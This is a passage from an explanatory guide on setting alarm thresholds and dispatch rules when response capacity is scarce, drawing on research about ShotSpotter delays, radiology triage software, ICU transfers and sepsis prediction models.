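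Several patterns in the draft suggest that the delays occurred because officers were busy. On days when a district had fewer officer-hours than usual, dispatch was 27% slower and arrival 17% later, compared with 14% and 8% on better-staffed days. The delay in arrival was close to zero between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when alerts were fewest, and nearly three minutes between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m.

Each additional alert in a district added about 6 seconds to that day's average dispatch time and 8 seconds to the average arrival time. Districts with sensors had about six alerts a day, which would explain about 36 seconds of the one-minute delay in dispatch. Arrival times rose by about 40 seconds more than dispatch times, so officers were also spending longer on the road, as one would expect if the nearest officers were often busy.

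The result for dispatch is more reliable than the one for arrival. Every call in the data has a dispatch time, but about 45% have no arrival time, probably because officers didn't report reaching the scene. Recording has improved only slowly, and in 2025 the police recorded arrival times for 59.6% of dispatches, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026).

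The rollout wasn't random either. The city started with its most violent districts, where it also opened centres with cameras and crime-forecasting software around the same time. Allowing for these centres barely changed the draft's results. Leaving out the ten districts that never had sensors made the estimates too imprecise to be conclusive, although they still pointed to delays. The study can't separate false alerts from true ones, so it measures the combined burden of all alerts.

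Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024, which offered a second test. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that average response times for the most urgent calls then fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors, about twice as much as elsewhere. However, City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* points out that the analysis compares the six months before the shutdown, which include the summer, with the six months after it, which include the winter. Violence falls in winter, and it may fall most in the areas that had sensors. Robert Vargas, who wrote the analysis, told a city council committee that it was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

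### What the sensors gained

The sensors did give police an earlier start. *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (Piza, 2024) reports that alerts in Kansas City came an average of 93 seconds before the first emergency call about the same shooting. This cut the total time police and ambulances took to reach the scene and get victims to hospital by nearly 12%. In Chicago, officers took an average of 8 minutes 6 seconds to reach an alert that nobody had phoned in, and 10 minutes 48 seconds to reach gunfire reported only by phone, according to WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024).

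By a rough comparison, a delay too small for any one caller to notice can outweigh this head start. A Chicago district has about 73 of the most urgent calls a day, so if each caller waits one minute longer for an officer, the added wait totals about 73 minutes. Six alerts that each come 93 seconds early save about nine minutes. The 93-second figure comes from another city, and the comparison counts all seconds equally, though they matter more to someone with a gunshot wound than to most callers. It also leaves out the benefit of detecting shootings that nobody phones in.

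Alerts without a matching emergency call create most of the workload. WBEZ reports that Chicago officers got them nearly three times as often as alerts with a matching call. These probably included both unreported shootings and false alarms. In Kansas City, police were 15% more likely to find no evidence of gunfire in the area with sensors than after an emergency call. But Piza notes that some guns leave no shell casings and some people who were shot at won't talk to police.

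Piza and colleagues found no fall in shootings in either city and no rise in the share that police solved. In a more favourable review of the technology for the Manhattan Institute, VerBruggen (2025) argues that its value depends on whether a police department has enough officers to answer the alerts. The Chicago results support this, since delays were about half as large on well-staffed days.

### When a false alarm jumps the queue

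In a hospital's X-ray department, a false alarm can delay other patients without creating extra work. Software can check brain scans for a particular disease and flag suspicious ones for the radiologist to read first. The radiologist eventually reads every scan, so a false flag only moves a healthy patient ahead of people who may be seriously ill.

The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 such products, and its researchers modelled this effect. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated one radiologist reading scans with and without the software. In the simplest case, the software looks for a blocked main artery in the brain, a cause of stroke. Other patients have bleeding between the brain and the skull, which is also urgent, but the software doesn't look for it.

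The average product on the market catches 92% of blocked arteries and wrongly flags about 9% of scans with no blockage. In the simulation, one in eight patients who had the relevant type of scan had a blocked artery, so about four in ten flags would be false.

The researchers then made the software increasingly sensitive, with the radiologist busy 80% of the time. Patients with a blocked artery gained the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the other scans it checked, even though most of its flags were then false. At that point, patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. Beyond that point, patients with blocked arteries gained less time because they had to queue behind other flagged patients, and the delay for patients with bleeding rose to about 50 minutes.

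Adding a second program to look for this bleeding ended the delays for those patients but made others wait longer. In a third simulation, patients with a different kind of bleeding, which neither program looked for, waited much longer. The second program also checked their scans, and its false alarms sometimes moved them to the front. This happened more often as the program became less accurate. A study that followed only the patients the software was meant to help would have missed the longer waits among the others.

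Both the savings and the delays grew as the radiologist got busier, because there is hardly anyone to overtake in an almost empty queue. Mastrianni and colleagues modeled a single radiologist because that shows the largest likely savings and delays. They say that real data supported an earlier version of the model with one disease and one program, but they haven't yet checked the version with several diseases against hospital records.

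### Moving patients to intensive care early

An intensive-care bed is like a crew that stays busy for a very long time, because once a patient occupies it, the next may have to wait for days. Patients who get worse on an ordinary ward and need an emergency transfer do badly, so a hospital might want to move patients as soon as their warning scores rise. But if it moves too many, it fills beds needed for emergencies.

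*An Examination of Early Transfers to the ICU* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2018) uses records from 21 hospitals in northern California. Every six hours, a score called EDIP2 estimated each ward patient's chance of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. Doctors tend to move the sickest patients, so simply comparing transferred patients with those who stayed on the ward would make intensive care look harmful. To avoid this, the researchers used the fact that patients are less likely to get a bed when the unit is nearly full, whatever their condition. They found that early transfer lowered the risk of death, most of all for patients with high scores.

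They then simulated a hospital that divides its ward patients into five risk groups and moves some of the groups early whenever a bed is free. Emergency patients always get a bed. If the unit is full, the patient closest to leaving has to go back to the ward. The table shows how many patients a week the unit would force out in this way:

| Groups moved early | 11 beds | 15 beds | 17 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
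| None | 15.3 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Two riskiest | 16.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Four riskiest | 19.0 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| All five | 22.9 | 18.8 | 16.7 |

Moving patients in the two riskiest groups made little difference to crowding, because very few patients are in those groups. In the 15-bed unit, moving them reduced deaths by about 5%. More than 90% of patients arrive in the lowest-risk group. Moving that group as well filled the 15-bed unit to 97% and more than doubled the number of patients forced out.

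Even so, moving everyone led to the fewest deaths in the simulation. The death rate was 3.4%, down from 4.4% with no early transfers. This estimate is probably too favourable, because Hu and colleagues assumed that being forced out early doesn't make a patient more likely to die. Earlier studies disagree on whether it does. The simulation did make those patients slightly more likely to need intensive care again.

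In *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues used the same hospitals' records with a newer score and ten risk levels. They also tested a version in which nobody is forced out and emergency patients wait for a bed, with a 6.8% chance of dying every six hours. In both versions, moving only about the riskiest 10% of patients reduced deaths and barely increased occupancy.

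Planners can easily overestimate their spare capacity. Suppose a hospital wants to keep its average occupancy below 72%. Based on the best estimates of how patients' conditions change, it could move 27% of patients early. But small errors in those estimates could push occupancy to 74%. To stay below 72% despite such errors, the hospital would move only about 10% of patients early.

In the version with waiting, as the hospital moved more patients early, emergency patients were more likely to find the unit full, but those who had to wait got a bed sooner on average. Beds became free more often because patients moved early had shorter stays in intensive care than those who had an emergency first, and the additional patients were less ill to begin with.

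A repair team that arrives before a pump fails may finish much faster than one that arrives afterwards. The two-crew calculation leaves this out, because it assumes that every dispatch takes six hours. The Early setting would prevent more events than the Middle one if its average dispatch took less than about 4 hours 55 minutes. But about three-quarters of Early dispatches are for false alarms, so most of the time saved would have to come from recognising those quickly and sending the crew home.

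## Setting the threshold and dispatch rule when crews are scarce

For the invented service, the Middle alarm setting is best with up to three crews, and the Early setting is best with four. Early gives enough warning of over 40% more events than Middle, so it is better when the share of its alarms that get a crew is at least 70% of Middle's share. By Erlang's loss formula, three crews can answer 56% of Early alarms and 83% of Middle ones, a ratio of about 67%. Four crews can answer 70% and 93%, which raises the ratio to about 75%.

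A service whose crew numbers change during the day can change its threshold too. Suppose it has four crews for half the day and two for the other half. Ignoring the changeover, it would prevent 1.87 events a day with the Early setting all day, 1.89 with the Middle setting all day, and 1.97 if it switched between them. The gain is small, but it requires no extra crews. Many aid agencies instead fix their thresholds in advance, and De Clercq, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that these thresholds may not account for differences in need or limits on what an agency can do.

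### Empty places and crowded-out people

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, worked out the best threshold for a service that can help only a fixed number of people. The service flags everyone whom a model scores above the threshold and encourages them to ask for help. Some flagged people never ask, and some people ask without being flagged. If more people ask than the service can help, it chooses among them at random.

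Flagging too few people leaves some places empty, while flagging too many lets people with little need take places from people with more. Flagging very few can also crowd out the neediest, because most requests then come from people the model ranked low.

In one of their examples, there are 100 people and 20 places. An unflagged person has a 10% chance of asking for help, and a flagged person has a 60% chance. The value of helping each person is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model ranks everyone perfectly. The last column follows from their figures:

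| Flagged | Requests from unflagged people (average value) | Requests from flagged people (average value) | Total value of the help given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 9 (0.45) | 6 (0.95) | 9.75 |
| Top 20% | 8 (0.40) | 12 (0.90) | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 7 (0.35) | 18 (0.85) | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 6 (0.30) | 24 (0.80) | 14.0 |

Flagging the top 10% leaves five places empty. Flagging the top 20% produces exactly enough requests to fill the 20 places, but eight places go to unflagged people, who gain little. Flagging the top 30% produces five more requests than there are places, but the total value rises slightly because unflagged people get only 5.6 places on average. At 40%, the total falls because the additional people flagged are less needy.

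Once every place is full, flagging one more person helps only if that person's value is higher than the average value of the requests already coming in. With the top 30% flagged, the average request has a value of 0.71 and the next person on the list has a value of about 0.70, so flagging that person would not help. The exact optimum is to flag the top 29%.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always the lower of two, meaning the one that flags more people. The first is the threshold at which the expected number of requests equals the number of places. The second is the threshold that maximizes the average value of a request. In the example, this second threshold flags the top 29%, however many places there are.

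| Places | Flagging needed to fill them | Flagging that maximises the average value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nobody | Top 29% | Top 29% |
| 20 | Top 20% | Top 29% | Top 29% |
| 40 | Top 60% | Top 29% | Top 60% |

After flagging the top 29%, the service should continue flagging only while places are empty, because another request then displaces nobody. With 10 places, unprompted requests alone fill the service, so a manager who cared only about full use would flag nobody. The help given would then be worth 5.0, compared with 7.1 after flagging the top 29%.

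The proof assumes that the number of requests always equals its average, which is nearly true for a large service. The result also depends on who asks unprompted. If those people are mostly the ones in greatest need, the service can flag fewer others, and if they mostly have little need, it should flag more. When nobody asks unprompted, the best threshold is the one that fills the available places.

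The two-crew service is like this, since every dispatch starts with an alarm. Two crews can make eight trips a day, close to the Middle setting's seven alarms, and four crews can make 16, close to the Early setting's 15.6. Matching alarms to trips therefore picks the best setting in both cases. But with one crew and four trips a day, it would pick the Late setting, which prevents 0.65 events compared with 0.87 for the Middle setting. Half of the Late setting's hits come too late to use, and Chan and colleagues' model doesn't include lead time.

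### When the more accurate model does worse

Hospitals usually compare warning models by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who later has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC summarises how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds, including those no hospital would use.

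Chan and colleagues tested how much this matters for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used records of 85,160 hospital stays at eight New York hospitals, and simulated shifts in which a physician assistant is responsible for 200 patients but has time to check only 10 to 100 of them. They assumed that, as long as the assistant has time, a flagged patient has a 60% chance of being checked and an unflagged patient has a 10% chance. The score was the number of checked patients who developed sepsis within eight hours.

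Two fixed thresholds, flagging the top 20% and the top 40% of patients, found up to 40% fewer of these patients than the best threshold did. A hospital would need about two-thirds more staff time to make up that loss. Flagging the top 20% suits a shift with time for about 40 checks. If the assistant has much less time, checks on low-risk patients use up time needed for high-risk ones. A shift with much more time leaves some of it unused. When very few checks were possible, the best threshold flagged only the top 5% to 8%, depending on the model.

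The researchers also compared a widely used commercial model (AUC 0.826) with one they had trained themselves (AUC 0.806), each at its own best threshold. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, their own model found 13.1% more sepsis patients on average, and up to 22.8% more, despite its lower AUC. It was better at picking out cases near the top of the list, the only part the assistant can check when time is short, while the commercial model did better further down.

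Chan and colleagues propose replacing AUC with "operational AUC", which averages the benefit over the capacity levels a service expects, using the best threshold for each. For shifts with 10 to 30 checks, their own model scores 0.39 on this measure and the comparison model scores 0.34.

A clinician roughly estimated the chances of a check, and the simulation counts timely checks rather than lives saved. The simulated assistant picks at random among waiting patients, which a real one might not do. But when the researchers had the assistant see the highest-scoring patients first, the fixed thresholds still lost up to half of the attainable benefit when time was shortest.

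### Ranking cases and taking the top few

A service that plans its work once a day or once a year does not need a threshold. It can rank all the sites and send crews to as many as it can reach. Heuton, Muench and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models*, studied this approach for preventing opioid overdoses, with a budget for 100 of the 1,620 census tracts in Massachusetts.

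Ranking alerts by score uses exactly the capacity available and needs only the scores to be in the right order. Singh's stock-market thresholds missed their false-alarm budgets because the models' scores shifted in later data, but a shift that affects all scores alike doesn't change a ranking.

Sending a fixed number of crews to the riskiest sites works poorly on quiet days. If even the riskiest site has only a 1% chance of flooding, a crew sent there will almost certainly be wasted. The service can avoid this by also using the cost-loss rule to set a minimum probability for dispatch.

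Ranking also requires all the candidates to be known at once. When alarms come one at a time, a dispatcher can't compare the 9 a.m. alarm with one that will come at noon, and waiting until noon would use up three hours of lead time. The dispatcher has to decide whether to send a crew now or hold it for a higher-ranking alarm that may come soon.

### Holding a crew in reserve

Suppose the two-crew service uses the Middle setting, and its forecast scores divide the seven daily alarms into strong and weak ones. Each day brings three strong alarms, each with a 60% chance of being followed by an event that a crew could prevent, and four weak ones with a 15% chance. That makes 2.4 preventable events a day, as before. The dispatcher could follow any of these rules:

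| Rule | Strong alarms answered | Weak alarms answered | Events prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm if a crew is free | 64% | 64% | 1.54 |
| Ignore weak alarms | 86% | None | 1.55 |
| Answer weak alarms only when both crews are free | 81% | 29% | 1.63 |

Keeping the last free crew for strong alarms works best. Compared with answering every alarm, it brings about a fifth of the improvement that a third crew would, without any new hiring.

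The rule works because sending a crew leaves the service less able to respond to later alarms. When both crews are out, the service can't prevent any events until one returns, which takes three hours on average. It normally prevents 1.63 events a day, or about 0.20 in three hours. Sending the last free crew is therefore worthwhile only if the visit has at least a 20% chance of preventing an event. A similar calculation gives a cutoff of 11% when both crews are free. A weak alarm, with a 15% chance, justifies sending a crew when both are free but not when only one is. If trips cost money, each cutoff should be higher.

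Miller (1968), in *A Queueing Reward System with Several Customer Classes*, studied the general version of this problem, which is deciding which customers to accept when the number of servers is limited. He proved that the best policy is to become more selective as fewer servers are free, turning away the least valuable customers first. Telephone engineers call this trunk reservation.

Miller assumed that the time a server has already spent on a job does not help predict when the job will finish. Moretta and Ziedins (1998), in *Admission controls for Erlang's loss system with service times*, show that the best policy can change when that assumption is dropped. For example, a dispatcher who knows that one crew will be back in ten minutes has much less reason to hold the other crew in reserve.

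Holding a crew in reserve also helps only if the scores separate good alarms from bad ones. Suppose the strong alarms had only a 40% chance of leading to a preventable event and the weak ones 30%. There would still be 2.4 such events a day, and answering every alarm would still prevent 1.54 of them. But holding a crew back would prevent only 1.32, because the crew would often sit idle while the service ignored weak alarms that were nearly as good as the strong ones.

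Ambulance services have the same difficulty, because a dispatcher judges a patient's condition from a phone call. McLay and Mayorga (2013), in *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors*, accounted for mistakes in this judgment when choosing which ambulance to send. They compared policies that err towards overestimating or underestimating the risk with one that ignores future calls. The more recent *Near-Optimal Dispatch Policies for Emergency Medical Services* offers a simpler method for weighing each call against future ones, and proves that the method gets closer to the best policy as the fleet and the number of calls grow.

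### A different cutoff for each level of busyness

The cutoffs of 11% and 20% are a small example of a more general result by Hu, Li and Wager (2026), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*. They consider services in which people arrive one at a time and each decision affects how busy the service will be for later arrivals. Under their assumptions, the best rule is to accept a person when

benefit to that person > cutoff for the current state of the service

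The state might be the number of free crews or the length of a queue. The cutoff is the total harm that accepting one more person would do to later arrivals. Because the cutoff depends on how busy the service is but not on the person's characteristics, the rule is much easier to learn. A service with detailed medical records and ten possible queue lengths has to estimate only ten cutoffs, plus the benefit for each kind of patient.

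Hu, Li and Wager tested the rule on a simulated emergency department with a regular queue and a fast-track one. The fast track works twice as quickly but has room for only three patients. All patients prefer a shorter wait, but a long one is especially harmful for a quarter of them. A rule that sends patients to the fast track whenever they would benefit sends almost everyone there, so it is often crowded when a patient who can't wait arrives. The best rule sends fewer patients and keeps some room free. The researchers' method came closer to this rule as its past data grew from 2,000 arrivals to 10,000.

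Managers shouldn't assume that the cutoff always rises as a service gets busier. In a simulation of a customer helpline, the best rule was especially selective about who joined the queue for human agents when that queue was short. Many callers would have gained a little from joining, but they would have lengthened the wait for callers who needed an agent more, and long waits discouraged others from calling at all.

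The practical difficulty for a crew service is estimating the cutoffs. A few lines of arithmetic are enough for two crews and two kinds of alarm, but with many crews, storms and changing travel times, the estimate requires a simulation or a long record of past dispatches. A simple reserve rule may provide much of the benefit.

### Cheap first steps

A cheap first step on a weak forecast, like training volunteers before building a dike, can also save crew time.

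Suppose someone at the two-crew service's base phones the site after each Early alarm. The call takes a few minutes and reveals two-thirds of the false alarms without dismissing any real ones. The crews then face 7.6 alarms a day instead of 15.6 and prevent 2.11 events, more than three crews can prevent at any setting without calls.

| Early setting with two crews | Alarms left for crews per day | Events prevented per day |
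|---|---|---|
| No calls | 15.6 | 1.34 |
| Calls dismiss no true alarms | 7.6 | 2.11 |
| Calls dismiss 10% of true alarms | 7.2 | 1.94 |
| Calls dismiss 30% of true alarms | 6.5 | 1.59 |

The service would do better with the calls than with the Middle setting and no calls, unless the calls wrongly dismiss almost a third of true alarms. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about two and a half hours of staff time a day, while every false alarm that sends out a crew takes six crew-hours.

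Some emergency call centres similarly send a different response to each type of call, such as a basic ambulance, an advanced one or a fire engine, according to the medical reference work StatPearls. This saves the most skilled crews for the patients most likely to need them.

A first step is useful only if it leaves the scarce crews free. Moving a crew closer to a possible flood uses little fuel, but may leave it too far away to answer other alarms. The first step should also be quick, since a call that took an hour would use up half the lead time the service needs.

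Chan and colleagues extend their theorem to two levels of outreach, such as text messages and phone calls, each with its own capacity. The best policy then has a threshold for each level, and each threshold again depends on filling places and avoiding crowding out.

### When waiting makes the choice harder

*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that waiting for more data can fail to help managers choose the right people, even when the prediction for each person keeps improving.

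In their model, each person has a fixed chance of failing in each period, for example by losing a home or dropping out of school. The planner sees a new sign of risk from everyone in every period but can help only a limited number of people. Anyone who fails leaves the group and can no longer be helped.

The people at highest risk tend to fail first, and they are also the easiest to identify. Those who remain have more similar risks, so they are harder to rank. Shirali and colleagues measure this difficulty as the chance of misranking two people chosen at random from those who remain. New data lowers that chance, but the loss of high-risk people raises it. Each new observation adds less than the one before, so the effect of losing high-risk people can eventually dominate, especially when risks are very unequal.

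Waiting would do harm even if it led to perfect predictions. Suppose 20 people each have a 50% chance of failing each month and 80 each have a 5% chance. A charity can fully protect ten people for the rest of a four-month period. Its current forecast is mediocre, so if it acts now, only six of the ten will be from the high-risk group. If it waits a month or more, it will know which group each person is in.

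| When the charity acts | High-risk people left to help | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Now, with a mediocre forecast | 20 | 6.4 |
| After 1 month, with a perfect one | 10 | 8.8 |
| After 2 months | 5 | 4.2 |
| After 3 months | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Waiting one month is worthwhile because the forecast improves a lot and there are still ten high-risk people to help. By the second month, half of them have failed, and the charity would have done better to act at the start.

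For a treatment that prevents all later failures, Shirali and colleagues derive a latest time after which further waiting can't help. This is half the programme's length plus an extra amount that shrinks as risks become more unequal or the budget grows. They conclude that planners rarely need to wait beyond the halfway point, but this is too strong for short programmes. If the budget covers one person in ten, the extra amount is more than eight time steps, even with the greatest inequality the model allows. The formula therefore doesn't rule out waiting until the end of a programme of 16 steps or fewer.

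Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations based on American school dropout records from a study that began in 1988. They let the planner spread the budget over time, and found that larger budgets favoured earlier help. Greater inequality in risk also favoured earlier help when they used a fixed budget and invented distributions of risk. These results assume that each person's risk stays constant. The researchers say their work doesn't by itself justify acting early in any particular setting.

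Their budget can be spent only once, whereas a crew can go out again after its cooldown. Waiting therefore does less harm to a crew service if the crew can do other useful work in the meantime. But the main danger is the same. If a flood service waits until it is certain about every village, the worst-placed villages will already have flooded, and it will mostly be using its accurate forecasts to choose among the rest.

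### Two measures that account for capacity

Unlike AUC and recall, *intervention efficiency* depends on how many sites a service can visit. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) defines it as the number of true cases a service reaches with a model, divided by the number it would reach by choosing sites at random with the same capacity. A score of 1 means the model is no better than chance.

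If the model raises more alarms than the service can answer, intervention efficiency is the share of alarms that are correct, divided by the base rate. If it raises fewer, the formula assumes the service answers them all and makes its remaining visits to randomly chosen sites.

The *fraction of best possible reach*, which Heuton and colleagues use, makes the comparison with perfect hindsight:

fraction of best possible reach = events at the sites chosen ÷ events at the best sites the service could have chosen

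The numerator and denominator use the same number of sites, so a score of 1 means no other choice of that many sites would have reached more events.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sites, 50 will have one event each. Model A raises 100 alarms, of which 30 are right. Model B raises 40, of which 20 are right.

| Visits available | Model | Events reached | Intervention efficiency | Fraction of best possible reach |
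|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 30 | 6.0 | 60% |
| 100 | B | 21.9 | 4.4 | 44% |
| 40 | A | 12 | 6.0 | 30% |
| 40 | B | 20 | 10.0 | 50% |

Model A is better for a service that can make 100 visits, and Model B is better for one that can make 40. Ranking the models by recall would put A first in both cases, and ranking them by false-alarm ratio would put B first in both.

The figure for Model A with 40 visits is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues' formula treats all of a model's alarms as equally likely to be hits, so the 40 visits reach 40% of Model A's 30 hits. A service that visited the highest-scoring sites first would normally reach more.

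In any one period, the two measures rank models in the same order, because both divide the number of events reached by a figure that doesn't depend on the model. They can disagree when analysts average over several periods, and the fraction of best possible reach can then be misleading. Suppose a service can visit one of two sites each year. In nine years out of ten, site A has one event and site B has none. In the tenth year, B has 20 and A has none. Always choosing A gives an average score of 90%, and always choosing B gives 10%, but over the ten years, visits to B reach 20 events and visits to A reach nine.

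Heuton and colleagues point out that ranking sites by their expected number of events doesn't always maximise this measure. They propose ranking sites by their expected share of all events, which would mean choosing A in the example. A service that wants to reach as many events as possible should keep ranking by the expected number and add up the events over all periods before dividing.

Training forecasting models to score well on the measure itself, instead of only to fit the data, raised the score on test data by about 0.04 for overdoses in the Chicago area but by less than 0.01 in Massachusetts. A method that balanced both aims raised the score by as much as 0.05 when used to choose 50 places to watch for endangered cranes in Texas.

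Neither measure accounts for lead time or for crews still out on an earlier call. An analyst can correct for lead time by counting only events that a crew could have reached in time. To account for busy crews, the analyst has to replay past alarms in order, treating each dispatched crew as unavailable for the full six hours.

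## Finding out whether the response prevented anything

Replaying past alarms shows which events a crew could have reached in time, but not whether its visit would have prevented them. The service's log doesn't show this either, because a prevented event and a false alarm both appear in it as an alarm with no event after it.

Suppose a service raises ten alarms and sends a crew to each. Without the crews, events would have followed six of the alarms. The crews prevent four of those events.

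| Alarms | If no crew had gone | After the visit | Logged as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Event | No event | False alarms |
| 2 | Event | Event | Hits |
| 4 | No event | No event | False alarms |

The log lists eight of the ten alarms as false, although the forecast was wrong only four times, because the crews prevented the other four events. If the crews had prevented nothing, the log would list only four false alarms, so a worse response makes the forecasts look more accurate. A manager who trusts the log may raise the threshold or close the service. One who counts every quiet outcome as a success will claim eight prevented events, twice the true number.

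The two-crew service has the same problem. At the Middle setting, four of its seven daily alarms are false, or 57%. But the crews prevent 1.54 of the three events that the other alarms correctly predict, and the log counts the alarms for those prevented events as false too, which raises its false-alarm ratio to 79%. Recall also appears to fall, from 75% to 59%, because the prevented events drop out of the total. If engineers then retrained the model on this log, they would be training it to ignore the cases that crews handle best.

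### What past data can show

Hospitals often test a warning model on records from before anyone responded to its alarms, which avoids this problem but creates another. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, determined what such a test can show.

Take a model that scores each patient once. In the old records, it raises an alarm for 100 patients who later deteriorated. Those 100 correct alarms are the most events that a response could have prevented, because it can't help patients without an alarm and won't save everyone who has one. If the response leaves a fraction ρ of each patient's original risk, then

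events prevented = (1 − ρ) × correct alarms

If a response halves the risk, responding to 100 correct alarms would prevent 50 events. If it reduces risk by the same proportion for everyone, a model with 100 correct alarms is better than one with 80, even if that proportion is unknown. But two models with the same recall and false-alarm ratio can differ greatly in how many deaths they help prevent, if one mostly finds patients who are already beyond help and the other finds patients whom treatment would save.

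Most monitors score each patient repeatedly, which makes old records harder to use. Readings taken after the point where the system would have raised its first alarm show what happened without a response to that alarm. If the system had been live, someone would have answered it, and the later readings might have been different.

Suppose a model checks a patient every hour for signs of an event in the next two hours. It raises alarms at hours 3 and 5, and the patient deteriorates at hour 6. Schuler and colleagues compare three ways of scoring this:

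- **By time step**, every check counts separately. The alarm at hour 3 is false, the silence at hour 4 is a miss and the alarm at hour 5 is a hit.
- **At a fixed time**, only one check counts. At hour 4 the patient is a miss, and at hour 5 a hit.
- **By first alert**, only the first alarm counts, and it is a hit if the event comes at any time afterwards. The patient is a single hit.

Scoring by time step assumes that nobody reacts to any alarm, so it doesn't give an upper limit on what a live system could prevent. Scoring at a fixed time does, but only for a system that runs at that one moment. Scoring by first alert gives both the limit and the right number of alarms for a system that runs continuously and raises at most one alarm per patient. Schuler and colleagues recommend scoring by first alert when a hospital has only old records.

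They applied all three methods to the Advance Alert Monitor, the hospital warning system described in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020). It estimates every hour whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 12. These are the results for an alarm threshold of 4%:

| Scoring method | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
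| Every hour | 406,987 | 28,879 | 7.1% |
| Four hours after admission | 12,591 | 904 | 7.2% |
| First alert only | 61,753 | 8,351 | 13.5% |

Every row uses the same model, patients and threshold, but only the figure of 8,351 is an upper limit on what the running system could prevent.

Schuler and colleagues simulated a trial to see how far the true value can fall below the limit. Each simulated patient was a point moving along a line, with a steady push to the right and random pushes in both directions. A patient who crossed a mark on the right had the bad outcome. An alarm triggered a strong push to the left, which came too late if the patient was already moving fast. They simulated 1,000 patients at each threshold and another 1,000 with no alarms.

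| Threshold | Upper limit from old data | Alarms in the trial | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 702 | 907 | 606 |
| 40% | 348 | 495 | 74 |
| 60% | 98 | 152 | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 24 | 27 |

In the old data, 77% of first alarms were right at the 20% threshold and 80% at the 40% threshold. In the trial, responding to alarms prevented 67 outcomes per 100 alarms at the 20% threshold but 15 at the 40% threshold, where most alarms were correct but came too late. The upper limits had made the lower threshold look about twice as useful as the higher one, but it was actually eight times as useful.

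The last row can't be a real effect, since responding to 24 alarms can't prevent 27 outcomes when each patient has at most one outcome. It must come from chance differences between the groups of patients. The paper also reports 500 old patients, which doesn't fit with more than 900 first alarms, so the limits and the trial results may not be on quite the same scale. Neither problem is large enough to explain the drop from 606 to 74.

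A service that knows its required lead can get a tighter limit by counting only the correct alarms that meet it.

### Alarms that come after staff have noticed

Even a correct alarm with a long lead time adds nothing if staff are already treating the patient. This is a particular problem with sepsis, because patients often meet the formal definition after a doctor has begun to suspect it. A model using the hospital's electronic records can "predict" sepsis hours before the formal onset from the tests and antibiotics the doctor has already ordered.

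The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. A 2021 validation found that it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct, with an AUC of 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. These figures were much worse than earlier reports had suggested.

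Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the model's accuracy came from staff. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of those cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal definition. The researchers scored the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

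| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before formal onset | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff acted, the model was no better than guessing. It used antibiotics as an input, which probably explains part of the drop. The task itself also gets harder early in a stay, when there is less information of any kind. The score of a simple comparison model that used no orders or treatments also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic replied that other organisations, with different ways of working, had published evidence of benefits to patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

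Epic released a second version in 2022, and it is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before formal onset, and still between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first sign that staff had recognised sepsis. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the typical lead of a correct alarm was:

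| Health system | Lead before formal onset | Lead before staff recognised sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

In Oregon, two-thirds of the apparent lead disappeared, and at least a quarter of correct alarms came almost no earlier than the staff's own first orders. Even the figures in the right-hand column may overstate the lead. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patients met the formal definition of sepsis.

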